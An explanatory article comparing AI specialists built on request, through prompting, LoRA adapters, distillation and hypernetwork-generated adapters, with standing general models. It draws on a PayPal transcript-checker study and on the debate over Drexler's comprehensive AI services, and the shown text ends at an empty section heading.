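# Specialized AI systems built on request compared with standing general systems

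## What counts as building an AI system on request?

An organisation with a new task for AI has two broad options. It can give the task to a general system, which is one AI model that is kept running and handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Or it can commission a specialist, an AI system made or adapted for that one task or a narrow family of tasks. A specialist counts as built on request when its makers start only after the task has come up. The choice is practical, but it also bears on a longer argument about the future of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that specialized services, including the service of developing new services, could supply what people hope to get from a single all-purpose agent. A service here means an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, following the glossary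 of the web forum LessWrong.

A company that collects debts with an automated phone system might want to check every call transcript against its rules. Those rules might require the system to disclose on every call that it is an AI and, when a customer pays, to read out an authorization script and get a spoken confirmation. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* describes a checker that Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) built at PayPal for almost exactly this job. It fills in 18 fields per transcript, some with pass-or-fail verdicts on disclosures, some with facts such as the amount collected, and some with written feedback.

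### Five ways to meet the request

Most AI models today are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. Developers of general models begin with a very large training run on broad data, which produces a base model that they then refine.

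The company could prompt a general model by giving it the rules and a transcript and asking for the 18 answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model can still do unrelated tasks, such as drafting a wedding speech. But each call costs money, partly because the model has to process the instructions again. Manoharan and colleagues put the price of one check at 2.5 cents with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5.5 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus. A prompt with many worked examples, 250,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), raises the price to at least 65 cents and the wait to between 30 and 90 seconds.

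Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. It can change every weight, but it takes less computation to freeze the original weights and train a small added set, called an adapter, that shifts the model's behaviour. The PayPal team used the most common kind of adapter, LoRA. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a downloadable Meta model with about eight billion weights, and trained an adapter about a fiftieth of that size on 219 transcripts labelled with the right answers. Twenty of the transcripts were synthetic near misses, in which the caller never mentioned AI but claimed, for instance, to be an "automated" agent.

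Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Here the company would run a large general model over a few thousand old calls and train a small model on its outputs, whether or not they are correct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mention researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) contrasts distillation with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs correct answers for the task and leaves the model's running cost about the same, whereas a student can learn from unlabelled material and costs less to run, roughly in proportion to its size.

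In practice, a system can combine an adapter with distillation. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a radiology study, prices a system that trains a LoRA adapter for a 12-billion-weight model on a distilled pool of 2,000 reports. An adapter doesn't make a model smaller, so the PayPal checker's speed comes from starting with a small model.

Training from scratch means starting with random weights. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. A checker for one company's calls would need far less, but it would still need more text than 219 transcripts to learn English.

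Finally, the company could ask a general model to write an ordinary program, then run that program without any AI. If a rule demands an exact phrase, a text search can check for it, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same answer every time. The PayPal system includes such a search. After the adapted model fills in its fields, the system applies five fixed rules to the result, and a text search always overrides the model on the AI disclosure field. Manoharan and colleagues report 100% accuracy on that field and attribute it to the 20 synthetic transcripts. That seems misplaced, because with the override the score would have been 100% even if the model had learned nothing about disclosures.

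Training the adapter, the student model or the model from scratch plainly counts as building. Prompting barely does, since it produces only a set of instructions, and it is best to treat it as ordinary use of the general system. The ordinary program is not an AI system in its own right, but it competes for the same work and often ends up inside a specialist, as at PayPal. The specialist must also be built after the request. If a vendor already had a debt-call checker for sale, the company would be buying a specialist that nobody had built at its request, and someone else would have waited for it.

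### Measures of comparison

A claim that specialists are "faster" or "cheaper" can mean several things, and six measures keep them apart:

- First-use latency: the time from the request until the new specialist gives its first usable answer.
- Response latency: the time a finished system takes to answer one query.
- First-use cost: everything the company spends before the first usable answer, on data, training, testing and labour.
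- Cost per task: the price of each further answer once the system is running.
- Quality: how often the answers are right, and which kinds of mistake the system makes.
- Transfer: the effect, good or bad, of learning one task on performance at another.

The measures diverge because training a specialist does work in advance that would otherwise be repeated for each answer. Training puts the disclosure rules into the weights once, so the prompt doesn't have to include them every time.

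The PayPal checker has a lower response latency than the general models, at about 2 seconds against 4 to 10, but its first-use latency must be higher. Before it could answer anything, people had to gather, clean and label the transcripts and train the adapter on four high-end chips. A compliance expert then reviewed 53 test calls by hand. Manoharan and colleagues don't report how long this took or what the labour cost. A general model could have returned its first verdict within minutes of someone typing in the rules, although the company would still have needed to test those verdicts before relying on them. First-use latency matters more than response latency to a manager who has one disputed call to settle this afternoon.

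Cost splits in the same way, and the cost per task depends heavily on how many tasks the system handles. The PayPal figure of 1.3 cents a check is the price of one chip, $134 a day, spread over 10,000 checks. At 1,000 checks a day, the same chip would cost over 13 cents a check, more than twice the Claude Opus price. The radiology study separates the two kinds of cost more clearly. Its running cost per report is the price of the hardware over three years of use, plus electricity, divided by the number of reports the machine can handle. Its one-time cost covers labelling the training data and a single fine-tuning run. That is still narrower than first-use cost as defined above, because it leaves out failed training runs and the hours people spent checking the result.

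Quality is the hardest of the six to express as a number. The PayPal checker got 83% of its 53 test transcripts entirely right, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. It was 90.6% accurate on the "disposition" field, which covers whether the system recorded the outcome of the call correctly. But it answered "pass" for all 53 calls, so it caught none of the wrongly recorded outcomes. Manoharan and colleagues also write that their system matches the accuracy of frontier models, but they report no scores for those models on the same 53 transcripts. The cost and speed comparison is better supported, though the models compared include GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and prices have changed since.

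Transfer becomes visible when the request changes. If the company starts selling insurance by phone, under different disclosure rules, someone can edit the general model's prompt but may have to collect new transcripts and train the specialist again. The first round of training could help the second, because the calls have much in common, or hurt it, if the checker has been fitted too closely to debt collection. Testing only on the original task would not reveal either effect.

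### Specialized or general, tool or agent

How broad a system's scope is and whether it acts on its own are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A tool AI returns information for people to act on, while an agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI". His example, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for an AI that can make plans, adapt over many uncertain steps and interact with its environment (for example, by creating files or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight.

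Neither definition mentions how many kinds of task the system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5, and the grades do not rise together. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024 that they consider with tools such as browser control, gets a 3 for each. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, matches Claude on generality but could only talk. The grades are the authors' own judgements and the products are old, but with Google Maps added they fill all four combinations:

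| | Tool: returns information | Agent: acts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized | Google Maps planning a route | Waymo's self-driving car |
| General | ChatGPT-3.5 answering questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet operating a browser |

The same weights can serve as a tool or an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish a financial adviser that only recommends trades from one that executes them. The same distinction applies to the transcript checker. If it fills in its 18 fields and a compliance officer reads them, it is a tool. If it is connected to software that lets it suspend the phone system, ring the customer back and correct the record on its own judgement, it becomes an agent, with no further training and without becoming more general. Evidence that specialized systems are cheap to build therefore doesn't show that agents are unnecessary. Drexler himself counts task-oriented agents among the services.

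### General models as raw material

Specialized and general AI systems are mostly no longer separate alternatives, since developers can make a specialist by adapting a general model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from about four years after Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), says the proposal left the impression that developers would train a new model for each task in the economy. The essay calls this extremely wasteful now that good performance takes so much computing, because it is cheaper to train one broad model and adapt it many times. In the essay's invented figures, automating each task separately might cost $1 trillion per task, while a general model might cost $999 billion once and then $1 billion per task. On this account, the only remaining reason to build specialists is that a large general model is expensive to run for work that a smaller one could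 do.

The public record fits this, with some gaps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. One IBM base model had 146 descendants over five generations, but not every descendant is a specialist. Only five of that model's 18 direct descendants were fine-tunes. The other 13 were quantizations, which are copies that store the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a layer of developers who adapt and repackage other people's base models. Three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Models made with adapters and similar methods rose from under 1% of downloads through 2022 to 8.8% in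 2025.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) adds that most generative models on the site rely on adapters, while classification-only models are almost always fully fine-tuned. It also reports that fewer than 30% of models have a named parent, so the family trees cover only part of the population, and they omit companies' private models. This evidence suggests that most specialized models descend from general ones, but no one has counted how many do.

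A flaw in the base model can carry over into every specialist that developers make from it, as *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* warns, and a better base model can improve both the prompted system and the specialist. The comparison is therefore often between a general model used directly and a specialist built from a general model, sometimes the same one. For the transcript request, the most informative test would compare Llama with the adapter to Llama with a good prompt, both with the text search attached. Manoharan and colleagues instead compared their checker with larger models from other companies, so it remains unclear how much of its performance came from the 219 examples.

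## Why might specialized services replace a general system?

Drexler argued that if developers can add a specialized service whenever a need turns up, the collection of services can in time do anything a single general system could, which removes the practical reason for building the single system. This argument does not require each service to outperform a general model at its specialty. The single system he had in mind was artificial general intelligence (AGI) as writers on AI risk in the 2010s usually pictured it, an agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. His report came out in January 2019, before general-purpose language models were in wide use, and some of its premises give reasons against building a self-rewriting agent but little reason against building a model that waits for a prompt.

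### Drexler's premises

Drexler starts by separating the development of an AI system from its use. He sees no reason for a translation service, for example, to include the machinery for designing AI systems. If development and use stay separate, development can use far more data, computing and time than any one translation does, and testers can examine a finished product that doesn't change during testing. In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained the separation through two uses of the word "intelligent". People call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can already solve hard problems. In principle, the expert could lose the ability to learn and still do the work.

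This premise has held up, but it gives specialized systems no advantage over today's general models. A chatbot's weights, like those of PayPal's transcript checker, ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, and its developers test it before release.

The next premise is that no single service needs every competence. Driving a car and proving a theorem draw on different skills. Drexler argues that to meet new demands, the world needs only a general ability to add competences, which means working out what a client wants, designing and training a system, testing it, and improving it in use. A self-improving agent would have to do the same work internally, which would hide the work without making it easier.

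That seems right about the agent, but it doesn't show that a system can be trained in one competence with much less work than training it in many. Translation is Drexler's own favourite example, and he notes that a translator would do better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He uses the example to show that broad knowledge can serve a narrow task without the system taking on wider aims. But it also suggests that specializing may save little training, because a developer who has trained a translator on all of that has already done much of the work of training a general model.

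Another premise is that machines can pool their experience. A thousand self-driving cars that share what they record gather a thousand hours of driving in an hour. In general, Drexler writes, N machines that share their experience need 1/N of the time to collect a given amount of it, and each bears 1/N of the training cost. If engineers correct a new kind of mistake in all N cars as soon as one makes it, any particular car has at most a 1/N chance of making that mistake. The cars also need less supervision, since a person has to advise on an unfamiliar situation once for the whole fleet instead of once per car.

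The benefit of pooling goes to whoever has the most deployments of a task, so a system built on request is poorly placed to gain from it. PayPal's checker, for example, began with 219 labelled transcripts and one customer. A translation service with millions of users gains a great deal from pooling, and so does a general model with millions of users if what it learns from one kind of work helps with another.

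Last, Drexler appeals to the division of labour. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations in parallel because each field depends little on the others, and a company that needs all three hires three people. He grants that someone must coordinate them, but says that coordinating them requires little of the knowledge each specialist uses. Most of the later dispute is about this claim.

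### Tiles, gaps and the wait for a new service

To show how separate services could add up to something general, Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, so a broader service is a larger tile. Gaps in the tiling are tasks for which nobody has yet built a service.

Drexler also roughly outlines how such a system could work. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, called embeddings, with similar items getting similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 for two arrows chosen at random. Drexler suggests giving tasks and services embeddings in the same space and sending each task to the nearest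 service. A task's embedding would record the kind of work, its subject, the form of output wanted, and limits such as how fast the answer must come. One search method he cites finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million entries in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to match products to customers at a scale of billions. Finding the right specialist among millions would therefore take almost no time, and developers would have less reason to make any one model broad.

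Some tasks will still fall between tiles. If a neighbouring service is close enough, developers can fine-tune it. Otherwise, Drexler proposes metalearning, training a system on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Such a system could produce the missing service "on demand". He calls it a "broad but high-latency tile" because it would cover a wide region of the space, but only after a wait. Its first use would also require data and computing for training. As a further backstop, he proposes AI research and development systems that would search through network designs, training algorithms and data sets. These would cover broader domains still, but would need more resources, and would pass parts of the work to narrower services.

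Building specialists on request can replace a general system only if few requests require building a new specialist, or if the wait is short when they do. Drexler gives no figures for either. Let p be the share of requests that require a new specialist, L the first-use latency, s the specialist's response latency and g the general system's. When p is small, the average wait with specialists is about s + pL, so specialists match the general system on waiting time only if p is no larger than (g − s)/L.

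Suppose a finished specialist answers five seconds faster, about the middle of the range for PayPal's checker. If a build takes an hour, no more than one request in 720 can fall into a gap without losing time overall. If it takes a day, the limit is one in 17,280. Reuse keeps p, the share of requests that fall into a gap, low. When every specialist starts from a gap and serves n requests, p is 1/n, so the one-day specialist has to serve at least 17,280 requests. Cost works the same way. The first-use cost is spread over n tasks and compared with the saving on each.

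Even this calculation is lenient, because it includes only the request that triggered the build. At 10,000 checks a day, the volume behind PayPal's cost figure, a one-day build would delay about 10,000 calls by half a day each on average. Saving five seconds a call, the checker would take almost 24 years to make up that delay. Faster answers alone would therefore rarely justify waiting for a build. In practice, a company would have people or a general model check the calls in the meantime, or it would accept the delay because the specialist was cheaper or more accurate.

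Missing services are a bigger problem for large projects. If a project needs 50 services and each has a 1% chance of being missing, independently of the others, about two in five such projects will lack at least one.

The system also has to detect when no existing service fits a task. A call selling insurance looks much like a call collecting a debt, so its embedding could land on the debt checker's tile, and the checker would return confident verdicts based on the wrong rules. Drexler expects that in a well-trained space, the distance between a task and a service will predict how well the service performs. Detecting gaps depends heavily on this, and product recommendation is weak evidence for it because a shopper can ignore a bad suggestion without harm.

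A general model could cover the gaps while developers build the specialists. This fits the tile picture, where such a model is a very large tile. But the specialists would then supplement a general system rather than replace it, and someone would still have to keep that system running.

### Do tasks come apart?

Richard Ngo, a critic of Drexler's proposal, discussed it with him for several months. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo wrote that he too expected AI services to replace people at most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He doubted that services could keep up with a unified system after that.

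His first reason was that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another service that wrote essays. He objected only to modules whose roles and connections people must specify, or at least understand. He thought people aren't good enough at designing such structures and that a system that learns its own will do better. He added that if any useful chunk of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would too.

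Drexler's report allows for closer connections than this suggests. Distinct components can still share internal representations, and what they exchange need not be human-readable. This answers the objection that separate services are inefficient, but it weakens part of the proposal's appeal, which was that people could see what passes between services. Each man supports his view of whether tasks divide with a favorable example. Running a chemical plant can be split into chemistry, finance and management, but there is no similar way to split up the work of understanding someone else's theory well enough to criticize it. The transcript checker's task is closer to Drexler's example, since everything it needs is in the rules and the transcript.

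Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient. Drexler would instead make the shared faculty a separate service that many others use. He notes that a system trained only on driving may never learn about children chasing balls, because this is rare on roads and common in playgrounds, so the car should consult a separate model of how people behave. This is a good example, but it supports Ngo's view at least as much as Drexler's. The model of people helps because it has broader experience, and the more services rely on it, the more it resembles a general model with specialists attached.

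The third objection, which has held up best of the early ones, bears directly on the high-latency tile. Ngo argued that a system able to pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would not need continual retraining, and that such a system would be familiar AGI rather than a service. He therefore thought metalearning fit awkwardly into a world of services. Drexler classifies it as a service that produces other services. In his account the learner hands over a separate, fixed product, while in Ngo's the learner goes on to do the task itself. This difference matters a great deal to the person waiting if learning takes a week, but they can hardly notice it if learning takes seconds. Prompting a general model is close to learning in seconds.

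### End-to-end training

Rohin Shah, who summarized Drexler's report on LessWrong in January 2019, raised an objection based on the recent history of machine learning. Engineers used to build image-recognition systems in stages, such as one hand-designed step to find edges and another to group them into shapes. End-to-end training replaces the stages with one network that learns to go from raw input to final answer. Computer vision and language processing had already made this shift, and robotics appeared to be following, so Shah concluded that end-to-end systems win wherever they are possible. He expected structured collections of services to come first because they need less computing. He then expected well-integrated systems to replace them task by task, once there was enough computing, data and model capacity.

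A network trained end to end to recognize faces is still a specialist, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one drawn from it. Drexler argued in a chapter that end-to-end training is a way of making services, and asked what it would mean to apply it to everything at once. In his 2018 talk, he imagined one learner meant to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He asked what its reward would be and why anyone would call that one task. He also told Shah that unified agents seem more flexible and efficient only because people imagine them as boxes with the mechanism hidden inside.

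The question about reward has since been answered by language models, which are trained on the single objective of predicting the next piece of text. With enough varied text, this produces a model that can discuss both chemistry and Greek, though the tennis robot would need more than this training. So one training process can cover many tasks, which Drexler had found hard to imagine. Shah's examples don't show whether the resulting model does each task as well as a system trained for that task alone.

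A reader of the summary suggested a middle course in which one language service feeds several others, such as a translator and a keyboard corrector, and each sends its errors back so that the shared service improves for all of them. Shah broadly agreed that this could work, but cautioned that the shared representation would get harder for people to interpret as the services became more integrated. If he is right, developers who want the efficiency of a shared service will have to accept less visible boundaries between services.

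### How large is the natural lump?

Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) recasts the dispute in economic terms. Both sides accept that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than the services' inner workings. They disagree about whether efficiency produces large "lumps", services so broad that breaking them up would be very wasteful.

Economists have long studied a similar "make versus buy" question about companies, such as whether a carmaker should make its own tyres or buy them. Making tends to be better when the item needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract that says what an outside supplier must deliver. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson notes that Marx expected unregulated firms to grow without limit, but most scholars no longer do. He thinks people writing about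 AI are repeating Marx's mistake, and also making the beginner's mistake of underestimating how hard it is to make large software systems without internal structure. He points out that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of structure.

The analogy helps sort tasks by how easily they can be contracted out. Checking a transcript is easy to contract out because the buyer can write down what counts as a correct answer, while Ngo's essay is hard because the understanding it needs keeps changing as the work proceeds. The analogy is less convincing as a forecast. Large firms are inefficient partly because managers run short of attention and employees have aims of their own, and neither limit obviously applies to a model that developers can easily copy. A system can also have specialized parts without separate suppliers providing them, just as a carmaker can have a department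 that makes its own tyres.

### The argument after language models

In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had pictured specialized systems supplying specialized services, whereas language models had shown that one general technology could supply many. He thought this weakened his argument about hidden complexity significantly, though not decisively. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He still favored the service model because developers were using prompts, fine-tuning and further training to turn general models into focused products. On this view, generality makes specialization easier. He now expected fairly stable patterns of delegation, in which versatile models interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He thought this was closer to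 current practice than freely matching tasks to tiles.

The revision partly answers the complaint in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the original report neglected such broad, adaptable models. It also reverses the order in the tile picture. In the 2019 version, specialists handled tasks first, and a broad, slow learner took on whatever they missed. Now a general model can immediately attempt most tasks expressible in text, so users no longer have to wait when no specialist covers their task. A specialist is added later if someone decides that the task is common or demanding enough to deserve one. It then has to meet a higher standard than before, because it must improve on an answer the user already has.

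*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that generality is the wrong goal for AI, and that even people don't have it. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better. In the paper's view, people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. The paper proposes aiming instead for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't, and measuring it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

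Part of the argument for specialized services is mathematical. Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem is, roughly, that no learning or search method beats every other across all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. The theorem rules out a universal system but implies little about a merely broad one, which nobody asks to handle every possible problem. Most conceivable problems are patternless, while the ones people bring to an AI system share language, arithmetic and facts about the world.

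Negative transfer is a better argument. When one network learns several tasks, they may compete for its capacity or push its weights in opposite directions, and performance on each can suffer. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that tasks with a common structure can also help one another, so experiments have to determine which effect is larger. Their main example is AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, which made dramatic gains by targeting one scientific problem. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would match it. AlphaFold shows how much a specialist can achieve, but no one has trained a generalist on the same proteins with comparable effort, so it doesn't show that a generalist would do worse.

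The paper also allows an exception for a general system that "internally recovers specialization" by routing different inputs to different parts of itself. Many large models work this way. Drexler had cited an early case from 2017, a translation network in which a managing component chose a few small "expert" networks out of thousands for each fragment of a sentence. The experts came to specialize without anyone assigning them roles. Both works treat this as evidence for specialization, and it is, but the developers trained the experts together as parts of one system, and customers cannot order one separately. The argument for replacing a general system is much weaker when that system can specialize internally.

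The paper improves on the 2019 debate by separating the idea of designing a system's stages by hand from the idea of choosing a narrow target, which Shah's objection had treated as one. The success of end-to-end training is evidence against the first but not the second. The paper accepts the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. As computing grows, Goldfeder and colleagues write, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

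Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, the speed of learning, is close to what Drexler's high-latency tile needs, though it covers only part of first-use latency. They report no measurements of learning speed. They also don't require the learner to produce a separate system for each task, and they leave the choice of architecture open. A general system that masters a new job by reading a page of instructions could therefore score very well on their measure.

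## How quickly can a specialist be made?

Software can now generate an adapter for a language model in under a second, but the same kind of adapter may take days if people have to label examples first. The longer a specialist takes to build, the more requests it must answer to make up for the wait. If it saves five seconds per answer, it must answer 720 requests to make up for an hour-long build, but only 120 for a ten-minute build. If the build takes less than five seconds, every request could have its own specialist without losing time overall.

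### Instructions, programs and small classifiers

The quickest way to specialize a general model is to tell it what to do. First-use latency is then the time spent writing the instructions plus the time to get one answer, which was 4 to 10 seconds with the general models in PayPal's comparison. If the task will recur, the company can save the instructions in a file, which developers of AI agents call a skill. A skill is a written procedure, such as a checklist for releasing software, that the agent's software looks up and adds to the prompt when a matching task arrives. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, gathered more than 106,000 skills from public websites and records of past agent work, so instructions for some tasks already exist.

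The drawback of putting a skill in the prompt is that the model has to process the instructions again at every step of the job. In *LatentSkill* (2026), an agent doing household chores in a text game processed about 1,210 input tokens per step with the skill in its prompt and about 440 without it.

A general model can also write a program that does the job. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 500-token program that searches transcripts for a required phrase takes ten seconds to write, and the program then checks each transcript almost instantly. The program should still be tested on a few real calls, because a search for "I am an AI" will miss a caller that describes itself as a "virtual assistant".

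For tasks without an exact rule, a small classifier, which can only sort items into categories, may be enough. Suppose a company wants to search 100,000 old calls for ones where the customer disputed the debt. A general model could label 500 of them, and a simple classifier could learn to predict those labels from the calls' embeddings. At 4 to 10 seconds a call, with 100 calls running in parallel, the labelling takes 20 to 50 seconds. Fitting the classifier takes an ordinary computer a few seconds more. The general model would need between one and three hours to go through all 100,000 calls at that rate, so it can be worth building the classifier even in the middle of a single database query. The classifier will repeat any systematic mistakes in the 500 labels, and it can't explain its decisions or do any other task.

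### How an adapter changes a model

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from a paper of the same name, *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Call one of them W, with d_out rows and d_in columns. Where full fine-tuning changes W itself, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W' = W + BA

B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, so BA has the same shape as W. Developers choose the rank, r, which limits how complicated the change can be, because BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, often written α/r, so that developers can try a different rank without retuning the training. B usually starts as all zeros, which makes the adapted model identical to the original until training begins.

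The adapter for W therefore has r(d_in + d_out) weights to train. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 of the original. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a total of about three million weights for rank-1 adapters on every matrix in Llama 3.1 8B. PayPal adapted a model of the same family and size.

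### Adapters generated from text

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. To make an adapter, software first encodes a piece of text as numbers. The hypernetwork turns those numbers into an A and a B for each matrix the adapter changes, and the software loads them into the base model. This takes a single forward pass, meaning the numbers go through the network once, without the repeated corrections of training.

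Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork that needs only a description of a task to produce an adapter for it. For math word problems, the description might say that the model must read each scenario carefully and use the data to work out a final answer. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, the team trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks with 128 examples each, and its adapters are for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* lists three versions of the hypernetwork, with between 5 and 55 million weights.

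On ten reasoning benchmarks, Mistral with generated adapters averaged 67.7%, against 60.6% when the researchers put the task description in the prompt instead. On eight of these benchmarks the team could also compare generated adapters with adapters trained on real examples of each task:

| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 60.0% |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 71.9% |
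| An adapter generated from the task's description | 73.9% |
| An adapter trained on examples of the task | 75.8% |

Skipping the examples lowers the score by only 1.9 percentage points. A single adapter shared by all the tasks already provides 11.9 of the 13.9 points that the generated adapters add, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on a broad set of tasks, and only two points from building an adapter for the specific task.

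Charakorn and colleagues also write that generated adapters "match" trained ones. They tested this on nine adapters that the hypernetwork had learned to reproduce, so somebody had already trained a specialist for each task. On new tasks, hypernetworks trained to copy adapters averaged 61.8%, compared with 66.3% for hypernetworks trained directly on task examples. The Decoder adds that scores depend on how closely a new task resembles the training tasks and fall when descriptions are vague. On the poster for the same work, Charakorn and colleagues report that performance also drops when the description doesn't match the task.

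Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where the team works, reports in *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* that both methods run in under a second. The more detailed timings are for the later method, Doc-to-LoRA. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter that stores a document's contents, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The base model first processes the document, and a hypernetwork with 309 million weights condenses the results from each layer into a rank-8 adapter. For a long document, the hypernetwork makes one adapter per chunk of up to 8,000 tokens. The method then stacks the adapters' A matrices vertically and places their B matrices side by side, which adds the chunks' changes together.

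To train this hypernetwork, the researchers had the base model answer the same questions twice, first with a document in its prompt and then with only the generated adapter. They adjusted the hypernetwork until both versions gave similar probabilities to each next token. On a sample of questions about short passages, the model with the adapter achieved 87% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt, and each adapter took 0.09 seconds to generate. On longer documents, the figures were 86% and 0.21 seconds. Someone with one question about one passage would therefore do better to paste it in. The adapter is more useful when there are many questions or the document is too long for the prompt. With a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, a model limited to 8,000 tokens found a number hidden in 40,000 tokens of filler almost every time.

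However, a specialist needs more than the contents of a document. PayPal's checker, for example, has to know the disclosure rules and apply them to a new transcript in a set format. When Charakorn and colleagues put the question into the adapter and left the passage in the prompt, the model's answers contained 59% of the words in the correct answers, but only 4% of the words it wrote were in the correct answers, because it rambled. The hypernetwork had learned to store facts but was poor at storing an instruction.

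Zhao and colleagues trained a hypernetwork to turn a written skill into an adapter. They trained it in three stages, first on reproducing about 101,000 skill documents from their adapters, then on using skills in conversations and multi-step tasks, and finally on using them inside a coding agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, the household text game, and scores out of 100 on SkillEval, a set of 100 practical jobs for an agent. The base models have four, eight or nine billion weights, as their names indicate.

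| Test and base model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Generated adapter | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 90.2 | 82.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |

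The generated adapters did very well on ALFWorld, but the game was probably not new to the hypernetwork. The second stage of its training included 44,574 records in a category called "other", which is nearly empty in the remaining stages. The trained adapter's ALFWorld data had 43,347 records, and the similar count suggests, but doesn't prove, that the hypernetwork trained on the same game. On SkillEval, the generated adapters lost to the trained one by about four points on two of the three base models. The trained adapter covered the whole benchmark, so these figures don't show how a generated adapter compares with one trained for a single skill.

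*LatentSkill* does include that comparison. Its training data had only 237 recorded ALFWorld games for five skills, or fewer than 50 per skill. Separate adapters trained on each skill's games completed 46% of tasks in familiar rooms and 50% in new ones, while generated adapters completed 74% and 69%. The hypernetwork had seen the same games but had also trained on about 171,000 skill documents, which probably made up for the shortage of examples. However, the test covered only the five skills in the training data, and a company with a new request would need a new skill.

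All these tests used base models with fewer than ten billion weights, which are often bad at following long instructions. The four-billion-weight model did worse at ALFWorld with the skill in its prompt than without it. A company that prompts a general system would normally use a far larger model, so these results are little evidence of whether a small model with a generated adapter would beat it. Even with the same small model, results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and set-up. Qwen3-8B completed 76% of ALFWorld tasks with a written skill in Zhao and colleagues' version of the test, and about 54% in *LatentSkill*'s.

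### The standing cost of a hypernetwork

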